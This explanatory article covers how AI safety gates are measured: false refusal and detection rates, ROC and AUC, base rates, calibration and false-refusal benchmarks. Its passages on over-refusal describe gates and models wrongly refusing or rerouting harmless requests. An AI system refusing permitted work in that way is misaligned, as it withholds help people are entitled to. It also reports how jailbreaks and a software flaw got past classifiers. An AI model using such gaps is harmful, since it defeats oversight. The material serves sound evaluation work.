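# Measuring AI safety gates: false refusals, attack detection and component comparisons

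## What is a safety gate, and how can it fail?

A safety gate is the part of an AI system that checks requests or answers for safety and lets them through, refuses them, or passes them to a weaker model. Developers put gates around large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, because a model that can explain chemistry to a student can also explain it to someone who wants to make a nerve agent. Gates are also called guardrails, safeguards, guard models or safety classifiers. A gate can fail by stopping a harmless request or by letting a harmful one through. Either error is easy to reduce if nobody measures the other, and this causes much of the trouble with published figures.

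### Where a gate sits

The simplest gate is the model itself, trained to refuse certain requests. On its own, this is a weak defence against jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a system's safeguards. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) tested a large set of machine-generated jailbreaks on a version of Anthropic's model Claude protected only by its trained refusals. The jailbreaks succeeded 86% of the time. Adding separate classifiers reduced this to less than 5%.

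A safety classifier is a second model, usually smaller than the main one, that scores text for harm and flags it when the score passes a set threshold. An input classifier scores the request before the main model answers, and an output classifier scores the answer. At every token (a word or piece of a word), the output classifier that Sharma and colleagues built uses the answer so far to estimate whether the complete answer will be harmful. The system cuts the answer off once the score is too high. Because scoring happens as the answer is generated, users can still watch it appear as usual. Errors in the software around the classifier can also make the gate fail. During one trial, a software error let attackers receive up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged an answer.

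Some answers look harmless alone but are harmful when read with the question. For this reason, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) replaced separate input and output classifiers with a single exchange classifier, which scores the answer together with the request. People hired to attack the classifiers found 13 serious vulnerabilities in 695,000 queries against the older pair and 2 in 226,000 against the exchange classifier, though two is a small number to base a comparison on. The exchange classifier also took about 50% more compute to run.

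A probe is a small classifier that reads the protected model's internal activations, the numbers the model computes anyway while it writes, so it needs far less computation than a separate classifier. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on one mid-sized open model needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with roughly 8 billion for a small separate classifier. Their final system is a cascade in which a probe screens every exchange and sends suspicious ones, about 5.5% of traffic, to a second stage that uses more computation. The probe can flag exchanges readily because a false alarm uses some extra computation but does not by itself cause a refusal.

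OpenAI uses a similar arrangement. According to its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), a fast first tier picks out conversations about biology or cybersecurity, and a reasoning model then checks them against the company's list of threats and blocks high-risk answers. For the two larger GPT-5.6 models, classifiers on the model's activations can also pause an answer midway while another check runs.

Deployed systems usually stack several of these mechanisms, and their false alarms accumulate. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, put seven safeguards around an open model. Separate measurements of each safeguard implied a combined false refusal rate of 60%, but the full stack refused 83% of harmless test prompts. Users can't tell which layer withheld an answer, so the rate for the whole stack is what matters to them.

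### What happens to a flagged request

The gate may refuse outright, stop an answer that has already begun, or use a fallback, which sends the request to a less capable model. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* describes a product that sends flagged biology requests to one less capable model and flagged requests about offensive hacking to another. Attempts to extract the model's private reasoning get no answer from any model. If the user has switched the fallback off, the conversation pauses instead. The checks cover everything the model reads, including files and search results, so text that the user never typed can trigger them.

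A gate's decision can also depend on who the user is. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a stricter boundary for accounts the company rates as higher risk. The same prompt may pass for one user and fail for another, and a test made only of prompts will miss this difference.

Errors are harder to count when the gate uses fallback, sending a request to a weaker model instead of refusing it. A harmless user then doesn't get the stronger model's answer, which counts as a mild false refusal. A harmful request still gets an answer, and whether the gate worked depends on what that answer contains.

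### Four outcomes, and the rates built on them

Suppose that someone tests a gate on 1,000 benign prompts and 200 harmful ones. These counts are invented.

| | Gate flags it | Gate lets it through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benign prompt | 50 (false positives) | 950 (true negatives) | 1,000 |
| Harmful prompt | 180 (true positives) | 20 (false negatives, or misses) | 200 |
| Total | 230 | 970 | 1,200 |

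Four of the standard rates come straight from this table. The attack success rate needs one more count, explained below.

| Rate | Definition | Here |
|---|---|---|
| False positive rate | flagged benign ÷ all benign | 50 ÷ 1,000 = 5% |
| Detection rate (recall, true positive rate) | flagged harmful ÷ all harmful | 180 ÷ 200 = 90% |
| Precision | flagged harmful ÷ all flagged | 180 ÷ 230 = 78.3% |
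| Flag rate | all flagged ÷ all prompts | 230 ÷ 1,200 = 19.2% |
| Attack success rate | harmful answers obtained ÷ all attack attempts | 12 ÷ 200 = 6% |

The false positive rate and the detection rate each use only one row of the table, so adding more benign or more harmful prompts of the same kind doesn't change them. Precision and the flag rate use both rows, so they change with the base rate, the share of traffic that is harmful (here one in six).

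An attack succeeds only if a harmful prompt passes the gate and the system then produces a harmful answer, which a grader (a person, a rule or another model) has to judge. Twenty harmful prompts passed the gate, and the table assumes that 12 of them drew harmful answers. The model may have refused the other eight or answered too vaguely to be of use. The attack success rate can therefore be much lower than 100% minus the detection rate. When Sharma and colleagues replayed a sample of prompts from human attackers, a model with no safety training gave harmful answers to only about 16% of them, probably because the attackers had reworded their questions so heavily to get past the gate. Trained refusals lowered this to about 14%, an input classifier to 2%, and input and output classifiers together to 0.5%. Much of the difference between this 14% and the 86% quoted earlier for trained refusals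 comes from the choice of prompts, because the researchers had filtered the set behind the 86% to keep only prompts that worked on an unprotected model.

Published reports sometimes confuse the flag rate with the false positive rate. Cunningham and colleagues report a flag rate of 0.05% on a month of real traffic, and define it as the proportion of queries refused. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, a summary for general readers, describes the same 0.05% as a refusal rate "on harmless queries". If almost all the traffic is harmless, the flag rate is a rough ceiling on the false positive rate. The two can still differ, because some of the flagged queries may have been real attacks, and the flag rate alone doesn't show how many.

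### Why neither error can be read alone

A worthless gate can get a perfect score on attack detection by blocking everything, or on false refusals by blocking nothing. The results below compare these two gates with one that flags 30% of prompts at random, using the same 1,200 prompts for all three.

| Gate | False positive rate | Detection rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| The gate above | 5% | 90% | 78.3% |
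| Blocks everything | 100% | 100% | 16.7% |
| Blocks nothing | 0% | 0% | undefined (nothing flagged) |
| Flags 30% at random | 30% | 30% | 16.7% |

The random gate is the useful comparison because its detection rate equals its false positive rate. The same is true of any gate that ignores content, however often it blocks prompts. The difference between the two rates therefore measures how well a gate tells attacks from harmless prompts. Overall accuracy, the share of prompts sorted correctly, is not a good substitute, because the gate that blocks nothing scores 83% (1,000 of 1,200 prompts) without detecting any attacks.

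Real systems have come close to one of these extremes. Human attackers spent more than 3,000 hours on a prototype from Sharma and colleagues without finding a universal jailbreak, a single strategy that works on most harmful questions in a domain. The prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude's website. A later version added only 0.38 percentage points to the refusal rate, but the human attackers had never worked on that version, so the resistance to attack and the low refusal rate were measured on different gates.

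OpenAI's figures for trained refusals in biology show the same thing on a smaller scale. GPT-5.4 has the best score of the six models listed on the most severe prompts, with 96.1% of its answers judged not unsafe, but it also has the worst score on benign biology prompts, wrongly refusing about 30% of them. GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest of the newer models, scores slightly lower on the severe prompts, at 94.3%, and wrongly refuses about 1% of the benign ones. Someone who saw only the results for severe prompts would choose GPT-5.4. OpenAI also reports detection rates for its separate monitoring system, 94.8% in biology and 80.6% in cybersecurity, but gives no false positive rate. The detection rates are hard to interpret without one, because a monitor could score higher by flagging everything. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) does plot safe handling of harmful requests against helpfulness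 on legitimate ones, but only for the model itself, without the gates around it.

### False by what standard?

All these rates assume that somebody has labelled each prompt benign or harmful. The label can be based on the operator's written policy or on the harm the answer would do, and the two can lead to different labels.

Suppose a hardware shop runs a chatbot whose policy bars every question about opening locks, because a few of the people who ask will be burglars. A woman who has lost the key to her own shed asks how to get the padlock off, and the gate blocks her question. This is a true positive under the policy but a mistake when judged by actual harm. The gate also blocks a man planning a boating holiday who asks how canal locks work. This is a mistake by either standard, since the policy doesn't cover canals. A gate can also follow its policy and still allow harm. For example, a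 burglar asks when most people in the suburb leave for work, and the gate lets the chatbot answer because the policy allows the question.

The choice of standard can greatly change a gate's scores even when the gate itself does not change. If the labels in the invented table came from a policy like the shop's, the 200 prompts labelled harmful might include 150 from people like the shed owner, of which the gate flagged 140, and 50 from burglars, of which it flagged 40. Relabelling every prompt by actual harm raises the false positive rate from 5% to 16.5% (190 of 1,150), lowers the detection rate from 90% to 80%, and lowers precision from 78.3% to 17.4%. Only the flag rate stays the same, because it does not depend on labels.

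In the strict sense, a false refusal means blocking, refusing or rerouting a request that the stated policy allows. This is the practical standard for testing because a labeller can check a prompt against a written rule. For example, Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes a rule that allows recipes for mustard but not for mustard gas. Judging by actual harm requires facts about the person asking, which the labeller rarely has. However, a low false refusal rate in the strict sense does not address the shed owner's complaint, which is about the policy itself.

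Developers use "false positive" in both senses. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) defines false positives as classifiers firing on "out-of-scope content", which is the policy standard. But it also applies the term to legitimate biology users whom the company knowingly blocked when it launched Claude Fable 5 with nearly all of biology barred. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a "safety margin" of requests that the company blocks even though it believes they are probably benign. Whether these blocks count as false positives depends on whether the margin is part of the policy. An operator could therefore lower its reported false positive rate by writing the margin into the rules, without changing the classifier.

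### Who pays for each error

A user who is wrongly refused loses work and sometimes money. According to its help page, Anthropic charges for some requests blocked before any answer appears, including those stopped by its biology classifier, to disrupt coordinated attacks on its safeguards. It says these categories have its lowest false positive rates. OpenAI warns that the checks on its Astra model can slow, pause or stop legitimate work, including defensive cybersecurity. When that happens, the people whose systems stay unrepaired are harmed too.

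A miss mostly harms people who never used the system, such as the owner of the burgled house or, in the cases that worry developers most, the victims of a weapon or a large cyberattack. The operator is also affected by both kinds of error, because false refusals drive away customers and misses damage its reputation. The operator chooses how to balance the two.

That choice depends on how much worse a miss is than a false refusal. In the invented table (assuming again that policy and harm agree), replacing the working gate with one that blocks everything would catch 20 more harmful prompts and refuse 950 more benign ones. The change makes sense only if one miss does more harm than 47.5 false refusals. That seems far-fetched for burglary tips but not for help with a biological weapon, and Anthropic defended its near-total bar on biology by saying that misuse there could be catastrophic. The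 threshold also depends on how rare harmful requests are. If they were a hundred times rarer than in the table and the gate were just as accurate, one miss would have to outweigh 4,750 false refusals.

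## How is the separation between benign and harmful inputs scored?

Most gates give each input a score, usually between 0 and 1, and stop inputs that score above a threshold. The 5% false positive rate and 90% detection rate of the invented gate in the previous section apply to only one threshold. A lower threshold would catch more attacks but also stop more harmless requests, and a higher one would do the opposite. A tester therefore needs to know how well the scores separate benign from harmful inputs overall, and how many attacks the gate catches at a threshold the operator could use.

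### Building an ROC curve

Suppose a gate scores five harmful and five benign prompts. The table lists them from highest score to lowest. Each row also gives the gate's rates if the operator set the threshold just below that score, so that the gate flagged that prompt and every prompt above it.

| Score | Label | Detection rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | Harmful | 20% | 0% |
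| 0.90 | Harmful | 40% | 0% |
| 0.80 | Benign | 40% | 20% |
| 0.70 | Harmful | 60% | 20% |
| 0.60 | Harmful | 80% | 20% |
| 0.45 | Benign | 80% | 40% |
| 0.40 | Benign | 80% | 60% |
| 0.30 | Harmful | 100% | 60% |
| 0.15 | Benign | 100% | 80% |
| 0.05 | Benign | 100% | 100% |

The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots these pairs of rates, with the false positive rate along the bottom and the detection rate up the side. It starts at the bottom left, where the gate flags nothing. For each row down the table, the line moves up by a fifth if the prompt is harmful and right by a fifth if it is benign, until it reaches the top right, where the gate flags everything. A perfect gate's curve would go straight up to the top left corner and then across. A gate that flags at random follows the diagonal, where the two rates are equal.

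Choosing a threshold means choosing a point on this curve. A threshold of 0.5 gives 80% detection with 20% false positives. An operator who wants no false positives on these prompts has to raise the threshold to 0.8, which halves detection to 40%.

### What AUC measures, and what it hides

AUC (also written AUROC) is the area under the ROC curve. It is 1 for a perfect gate and about 0.5 for one that scores prompts at random. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen harmful prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen benign one, with ties counting as half. The ten prompts above make 25 pairs of one harmful and one benign prompt. The harmful prompt scores higher in 20 of them, so the AUC is 0.80.

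The area under the curve equals the chance that a randomly chosen harmful prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen benign one. Each benign prompt adds a strip to the area, a fifth wide and as tall as the share of harmful prompts that score higher than it. The strips add up to the average of those shares, which is that chance.

AUC is convenient because it needs no threshold and doesn't change with the base rate. However, it gives equal weight to every benign prompt, while an operator who can tolerate very few false refusals cares mostly about the benign prompts with the highest scores. Consider two hypothetical gates:

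| | AUC | Detection rate at a 0.1% false positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Gate A | 0.97 | 30% |
| Gate B | 0.95 | 70% |

Gate A has the better AUC but misses more than twice as many attacks at this setting. It catches 30% of attacks, and the rest outscore about 96% of benign prompts on average. That raises its AUC, but the gate still misses those attacks when it may flag only one benign prompt in 1,000. Gate B catches 70% of attacks, and the rest outscore only about 83% of benign prompts on average. An operator might still prefer Gate A as a low-compute first stage in a cascade, where a false alarm only uses some extra computation.

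Which of two detectors catches more attacks can depend on the threshold, even when one has a higher AUC. In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) tested detectors that read a model's internal signals against twelve families of published jailbreaks. On the open model Llama-3, a detector called MTK had an average AUC of 0.962, and a simple linear probe had 0.938. With thresholds set to flag 1% of harmless prompts from real users, MTK caught 17.4% of attacks and the probe caught 41.6%. At 5%, MTK caught more, 74.2% against the probe's 68.3%.

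A curve can also rise suddenly. For one family of jailbreaks on Llama-2, MTK had an AUC of 0.942 but caught only 11.4% of attacks at a false positive rate of 5.4%, compared with all of them at 7.6%. Nearly all these attacks scored just below the first threshold, so lowering it slightly was enough to catch them. It is therefore safer to report detection at several false positive rates, or to plot the curve at low false positive rates, than to rely on one point.

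### Detection at a fixed false positive rate

To measure detection at a fixed false positive rate, the tester sets the threshold at the score that only, say, 1% of a set of benign prompts exceed, then counts how many harmful prompts score above it. Tehabsim and colleagues credit the case for this measure to earlier security research by Carlini and colleagues, who argued that AUC averages over high false positive rates at which nobody would run a detector.

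The measure can still mislead if the benign prompts don't resemble real traffic. Tehabsim and colleagues first set MTK's threshold on Llama-2 to flag 5% of a curated set of instructions. At that threshold it appeared to catch 97% of attacks, but it also flagged 24% of harmless prompts from real users. When they set the threshold on real users' prompts instead, the false positive rate fell to 5.4% and detection fell to 57%, because much of the original detection rate had come from flagging too many prompts of every kind.

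Testers should therefore measure the false positive rate again on fresh benign prompts and report the result beside the target. Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) did this in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* for a probe that looks for hacking in an AI agent's work. They set its thresholds to flag at most 5% of benign sessions. It flagged 5.4% in their main test but 0.56% of ordinary coding sessions from another source, because the main test contained harder cases.

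The same paper shows why gates should have the same measured false positive rate when their detection rates are compared. On a public set of 1,000 harmful and 750 benign requests, with thresholds meant to give 1% false positives, the probe caught 67.6% of harmful requests. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a general language model prompted to act as a classifier, caught 52.7%. But the probe also flagged 15 of the benign requests, while DeepSeek flagged one, so part of the probe's lead may come from flagging more requests overall.

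A false positive rate also needs a unit, such as messages or sessions. Suppose a gate checks each of 50 messages in a session and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless messages. If the errors are independent, it will interrupt about 4.9% of harmless sessions. Alfano and colleagues set their thresholds by session because one false flag can interrupt a harmless task.

**Partial AUC** is a compromise between the full curve and a single point. It measures the area only up to some maximum false positive rate. In the ten-prompt example, the area up to 20% is 0.08 out of a possible 0.20. Alfano and colleagues use a limit of 10% and rescale the result so that guessing scores 0.5 and perfect detection scores 1. The usual way to do this is:

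standardised partial AUC = ½ × [1 + (area − area from guessing) ÷ (largest possible area − area from guessing)]

For the ten prompts, guessing would give an area of 0.02, so the standardised figure is ½ × (1 + 0.06 ÷ 0.18), or 0.67.

On the 1,750 requests, the probe had the highest full AUC, at 0.962, compared with 0.948 to 0.957 for three language models used as classifiers. It had the lowest partial AUC, at 0.867, compared with 0.877 to 0.893 for the language models. The standard errors are about 0.01, so these gaps are too small to settle which is better, but changing the measure moved the probe from first to last. Partial AUC can also hide poor performance at very strict settings. If an operator plans to run a gate at a 0.1% false positive rate, 99% of the range up to 10% consists of looser settings than the one they will use.

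### When attacks are rare

The effect of a 0.1% false positive rate depends on how many exchanges are harmless. Suppose a system handles 1,000,000 exchanges, 100 of them harmful, and a gate detects 95% of the harmful ones. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, the gate catches 95 harmful exchanges and wrongly flags about 1,000 of the 999,900 harmless ones, so only about 9% of its flags are correct.

| False positive rate | Attacks flagged | Benign exchanges flagged | Precision |
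|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95 | about 10,000 | 0.9% |
| 0.1% | 95 | about 1,000 | 8.7% |
| 0.05% | 95 | about 500 | 16.0% |

If π is the base rate, D the detection rate and F the false positive rate, then:

precision = πD ÷ [πD + (1 − π)F]

Detecting more attacks would barely improve precision here. A gate that caught all 100 attacks at a 0.1% false positive rate would have a precision of 9.1% instead of 8.7%. For half the flags to be correct, the false positive rate would have to fall to roughly 1 in 10,500.

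Axelsson (2000) brought this argument to computer security in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, which is about software that watches computer networks for break-ins. Axelsson imagined a small site that produces 1,000,000 log records and suffers two intrusions a day, each leaving traces in ten records. Even with perfect detection, only 66% of alarms would be real at a false alarm rate of 1 in 100,000. With a more realistic detection rate of 70%, the share would be 58%. At a false alarm rate of 1 in 1,000, about 2% of alarms would be real, and Axelsson expected that the person responsible for security would soon ignore them all.

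Axelsson recommended comparing false alarms with the number of intrusions expected, rather than with the number of harmless events that could have set off an alarm. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026) similarly reports detection rates alongside false alarms per day. One of its systems found 61% of attacks with 5.8 false alarms a day, and another found 54% with 2.2.

The harm from low precision depends on what happens after a flag. If a gate only refuses the request, a precision of 9% may be acceptable, because it affects only one harmless exchange in 1,000. The same precision would be alarming if the operator banned every flagged user or asked staff to read every flagged conversation. In a cascade, a second stage can remove most of the false alarms. The 1,095 flagged exchanges contain 95 attacks, so harmful requests make up nearly 9% of the second stage's input,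 compared with 0.01% of all traffic. If the second stage kept 95% of the attacks and 1% of the false alarms, about 90% of the final flags would be correct. This estimate is probably optimistic, because the benign requests that the first stage wrongly flags are likely to be the hardest ones for the second stage too.

The base rate also affects several popular summary measures. F1 combines precision and the detection rate into one number, their harmonic mean:

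F1 = 2 × precision × detection rate ÷ (precision + detection rate)

The next table uses the hypothetical gate from the previous section, with 90% detection and a 5% false positive rate, and varies only the share of inputs that are harmful.

| Harmful inputs | Precision | F1 | Accuracy | Accuracy of a gate that blocks nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 94.7% | 0.92 | 92.5% | 50% |
| 1 in 6 | 78.3% | 0.84 | 94.2% | 83.3% |
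| 1 in 10,000 | 0.18% | 0.004 | 95.0% | 99.99% |

The gate's ROC curve is the same in all three rows, so it separates attacks from harmless requests equally well in each. But its F1 falls from 0.92 on a balanced test suite to 0.004 on traffic where attacks are rare. F1 can also make a useless gate look good, since one that blocks everything scores 0.67 on a balanced suite. Accuracy has a similar flaw, because a gate that blocks nothing scores higher as attacks become rarer.

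A precision-recall curve plots precision against the detection rate (recall) as the threshold moves. It is more informative than an ROC curve when attacks are rare, because it compares false alarms directly with attacks caught. But precision depends on the mixture of prompts in the test suite, so a curve from a balanced suite is a poor guide to precision on real traffic. In the ten-prompt example, a threshold of 0.5 gives 80% precision. If only one request in 10,000 were harmful, the same threshold would give 0.04%. A tester with a reasonable estimate of the real base rate can use the precision formula to redraw the curve.

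### Choosing a threshold by cost

Weighing misses against false refusals, as in the previous section, also gives a rule for choosing a threshold. Suppose that one miss does as much harm as λ false refusals. The expected cost per exchange, measured in false refusals, is then:

cost = (1 − π)F + πλ(1 − D)

The operator should pick the threshold that causes the least total harm. For example, raising the false positive rate from 0.1% to 1% in the traffic above would add about 9,000 false refusals. If this raised detection from 95% to 98%, the gate would catch three more attacks. The change is worthwhile only if one missed attack does more harm than 3,000 false refusals. On an ROC curve, the best point is where the slope falls to (1 − π) ÷ (πλ).

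*Benchmarking Open-Source Safety Guard Models* compares 14 models on 79,331 samples and treats recall as the most important measure, on the grounds that missing harmful content is riskier than a false alarm. That is often true of a single error, but if harmless requests outnumber harmful ones by 10,000 to one, the operator needs to know how much riskier a miss is.

To choose thresholds for probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks, Google DeepMind minimised a weighted average of error rates (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026, *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*). The weights were 50 for the false positive rate on ordinary requests, 5 for the miss rate, and 2 for the false positive rate on harmless security questions that resemble attacks.

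These weights count a percentage point of false positives ten times as heavily as a percentage point of misses, but how they compare a single false refusal with a single miss depends on how common harmful requests are. If one request in 10,000 is harmful, a rise of one percentage point in the false positive rate affects about 10,000 times as many requests as the same rise in the miss rate, so one miss counts as much as about 1,000 ordinary false refusals. If one request in ten is harmful, the two errors count about equally.

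Kramár and colleagues also rank their classifiers by the weighted average, which can hide a serious weakness. One simple linear probe missed 99% of attacks in very long prompts, yet its weighted error was only 6.2%.

### Does a score of 0.9 mean 90% harmful?

If a gate's score is a true probability of harm, the best threshold depends only on λ, the number of false refusals that are as bad as one miss. On average, flagging an input that has probability p of being harmful causes 1 − p false refusals, and letting it through is as bad as λp false refusals. The gate should therefore flag whenever p is above 1 ÷ (1 + λ). If a miss is as bad as 99 false refusals, the threshold is 1%.

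A gate is calibrated if its scores are accurate probabilities, so that 90% of the inputs scored 0.9 are harmful. AUC can't test this because it depends only on the order of the scores. Dividing all of a calibrated gate's scores by ten would ruin the calibration but leave the AUC unchanged.

The usual measure of calibration is expected calibration error. A model's confidence is the probability it gives to its own verdict, whether that is "safe" or "unsafe". The tester groups the verdicts by confidence, finds the gap between average confidence and actual accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps, weighting each by the size of its group. Suppose a model makes 100 decisions with 95% confidence and gets 80 right, then makes 100 with 65% confidence and gets 60 right. The gaps are 15 and 5 percentage points, so the calibration error is 10%.

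Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024) measured the calibration of nine guard models on twelve test sets in *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*. The models tended to be overconfident, and several gave most of their verdicts with more than 90% confidence. WildGuard, the best of them at judging prompts, still had an average calibration error of 14.4% on that task. On a set of jailbreaks, its verdicts were mostly right (an F1 of 92.8%), but its confidence was a poor guide to which ones were wrong (a calibration error of 34.9%).

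Temperature scaling is a simple correction for overconfidence. It converts each score to log-odds, divides by a single number T (the temperature), and converts back. The tester picks the T that best fits a set of labelled examples. With T = 5, a score of 0.99 becomes about 0.71. Scores keep their order and stay on the same side of 0.5, so the ROC curve and the verdicts at a 0.5 threshold don't change.

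Akinrele and Gowda (2026), in *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent*, warn that a badly calibrated detector may rank attacks correctly and still give many of them scores below a strict threshold. This is a danger if the operator picks a threshold such as 0.9 without checking it against the detector's actual scores. It is less of a concern if the operator sets the threshold from the scores of benign prompts, as described above, because temperature scaling then moves the threshold along with the scores and the gate catches the same attacks as before.

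Calibration also depends on the base rate. Suppose a gate is perfectly calibrated on a suite where half the prompts are harmful, so a score of 0.9 means a 90% probability that a prompt is harmful. If only one request in 10,000 is harmful in real use, and the gate scores harmful and benign requests as it did on the suite, the same score means a probability of about 0.09%. A gate calibrated on a balanced suite therefore needs recalibrating before its scores can be read as probabilities in real traffic.

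A gate can also use confidence scores to abstain, passing uncertain cases to a person or a stronger model. Abstaining helps only if the low-confidence cases are the ones the gate tends to get wrong. Temperature scaling can't improve this, because it doesn't change which cases have the lowest confidence.

Kramár and colleagues set two thresholds on their probe's score. The probe lets through prompts that score below the lower threshold and flags those that score above the upper one. A language model classifies the rest. Sending 8% of prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower weighted error than using either the probe or Flash alone, although the uncertainty was large enough that the true order could be different.

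### The Safety-Flag benchmark

Hu (2026), in *Safety-Flag*, brings error rates, calibration and abstention together in one test. The benchmark takes about 200 items from each of seven public safety test sets, roughly half of them harmful. Every general-purpose model gets the same instruction to flag an item or not and to give its confidence. Hu also tested four dedicated guard models on the same items. These are some of the results for general-purpose models:

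| Model | Accuracy | False positive rate | Miss rate | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 86.4% | 18.6% | 8.7% | 12.6% |
| gpt-4.1-mini | 84.7% | 5.7% | 24.9% | 14.6% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 82.7% | 27.2% | 7.5% | 16.8% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 67.8% | 9.8% | 54.1% | 12.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 53.6% | 84.8% | 7.7% | 36.8% |

Gemma-2-9B and gpt-4.1-mini have nearly the same accuracy but make opposite mistakes. Gemma flags more than a quarter of benign items and misses few harmful ones, while gpt-4.1-mini rarely flags benign items but misses a quarter of harmful ones. An operator who looked only at accuracy might treat them as interchangeable.

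Some of this difference may come from the models' thresholds rather than how well they separate benign from harmful items, because Hu uses each model's own verdict instead of setting thresholds to give equal false positive rates. The models answer by choosing option A or B, and for Gemma and OLMo the direction of error depends partly on the arbitrary choice of which letter stands for which verdict. When Hu swapped the letters, Gemma's false positive rate on items from one test set fell from 25% to 6%, and its miss rate rose from 12% to 30%. OLMo changed even more on a set of moral judgements, going from missing 80% of harmful items to wrongly flagging 73% of benign ones.

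Good calibration didn't guarantee good decisions. OLMo had one of the lowest calibration errors but missed more than half of the harmful items. All six of Hu's main general-purpose models were overconfident, and temperature scaling cut their calibration error by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0 without changing any verdicts. Abstention helped some models much more than others. When a person took over the half of the items on which each model was least confident, the error rate on the rest fell from 17.3% to 8.4% for Gemma, but only from 32.2% to 24.7% for OLMo.

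The dedicated guard models wrongly flagged fewer benign items than the general-purpose models did, but some missed many harmful ones. Llama Guard 3 had a false positive rate of 4.8% and a miss rate of 34.5%, compared with averages of 32.9% and 18.2% for the general-purpose models on the same items. ShieldGemma missed 50.2% of harmful items, partly because its policy covers only four types of harm. WildGuard had a better balance, with a false positive rate of 13.1% and a miss rate of 10.9%, but its training data overlapped with one of the test sets.

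Hu also applies the rule for weighing misses against false alarms to the general-purpose models. If 1% of content is harmful and a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm, OLMo's errors do the least harm of the models in that comparison, equivalent to about 0.15 false alarms per item. But a gate that flagged nothing would do less harm, at 0.10. The same formula gives about 0.08 for gpt-4.1-mini, which Hu leaves out of the comparison. Before choosing the gate with the lowest score on such a list, an operator should check that it is better than having no gate.

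## How is false refusal measured?

Testers measure false refusal by sending benign prompts to a gate and counting how many it blocks, refuses or reroutes. The result depends heavily on which prompts they choose and what they count as a refusal.

### Ordinary requests and hard ones

Test suites use two kinds of benign prompt. Ordinary prompts are common requests, such as help with an email or a sum. Hard prompts look dangerous but aren't, such as "How do I kill a Python process?", which asks how to stop a computer program.

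The refusal rate on ordinary prompts estimates how often a gate blocks a typical user's harmless requests, provided the prompts resemble real traffic. The rate on hard prompts estimates how well the gate distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones that share their vocabulary or subject. A gate that blocks every prompt containing the word "kill" will do well on ordinary prompts and badly on hard ones. Most users would barely notice it, but a nurse who asks about fatal doses or an analyst who asks about malware could face refusals from a similar gate every day.

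Averaging the two rates gives a number that depends mostly on the mixture of prompts. Consider two invented gates:

| | Gate A | Gate B |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompts refused | 0.2% | 2% |
| Hard prompts refused | 40% | 10% |
| Average if half the prompts are hard | 20.1% | 6% |
| Average if 1 prompt in 1,000 is hard | 0.24% | 2.0% |

Gate B looks more than three times better on the first mixture, and Gate A looks more than eight times better on the second. Testers should therefore report the two rates separately. An operator who knows how common hard requests are in its own traffic could weight the rates to match, but the result would be rough because the prompts in a hard suite are not a random sample of the hard requests people make. Testers often choose prompts because models refused them.

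### What an average over easy prompts hides

Even ordinary prompts differ in difficulty. In *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics*, Mohammad and Bayazıt (2026) describe HERALD, a classifier that reads a language model's activations at every layer and uses how they change to judge whether a prompt is harmful. They ran it on seven sets of benign prompts with four host models. The ranges below cover the four hosts.

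| Benign prompts | Wrongly flagged |
|---|---|
| Code | 0% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 0% |
| Exam questions (MMLU) | 0.3–0.6% |
| Reasoning puzzles (BBH) | 0.4–0.6% |
| Mixed chat tasks (MT-Bench) | 0–1.2% |
| Questions that invite common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 2.1–2.9% |
| General instructions (Alpaca) | 2.9–6.1% |
| Average of the seven | 1.1–1.4% |

Mohammad and Bayazıt's conclusion that HERALD wrongly flags fewer than 1.5% of benign prompts holds for the average across seven sets of prompts, but not for general instructions, the set that is probably closest to what people ask a chatbot. With the Mistral model as host, HERALD flagged 6.1% of general instructions, compared with an average of 1.4% across the sets. The average gives every set equal weight, including two on which HERALD made no mistakes, so adding another set of mathematics problems would lower it without improving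 the gate. On a service whose traffic was 80% general instructions and 20% code, the rate with that host would be about 4.9%, more than three times the average.

The perfect scores on code and mathematics are weak evidence that a gate can handle difficult cases, because few harmful requests look like a school maths problem. None of the seven sets consists of prompts written to look dangerous. HERALD's F1 scores on XSTest, which does contain such prompts, are between 90.8 and 95.8 out of 100. F1 combines false positives and false negatives, so a reader can't work out the false positive rate from these scores.

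### How the hard suites were built

Röttger and colleagues published XSTest in 2024, and later suites have largely followed its design. It has 250 safe prompts of ten types, including words with two meanings, figurative language and questions about violent events in history. It also has 200 unsafe contrast prompts, so a gate can't score well by letting everything through. People wrote the prompts by hand, which kept the suite small.

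OR-Bench, which Cui and colleagues released the same year, used language models to write its prompts, so it could include about 80,000 across ten categories of sensitive subject. A subset of around 1,000 prompts was difficult even for the leading models of the time. A large suite makes it easier to compare topics, but generated prompts can be repetitive. In *FalseReject*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025) criticise OR-Bench for generating prompts in a single round, with too little variety and quality control.

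Their own suite, FalseReject, uses several models in a loop:

1. A model extracts people, places, objects and ideas from known toxic prompts, to give the new prompts varied subjects.
2. A second model uses these to write a prompt that looks harmful but isn't.
3. A third model judges whether the prompt is really unsafe.
4. A pool of other models tries to answer the prompt. It survives only if at least one of them refuses.
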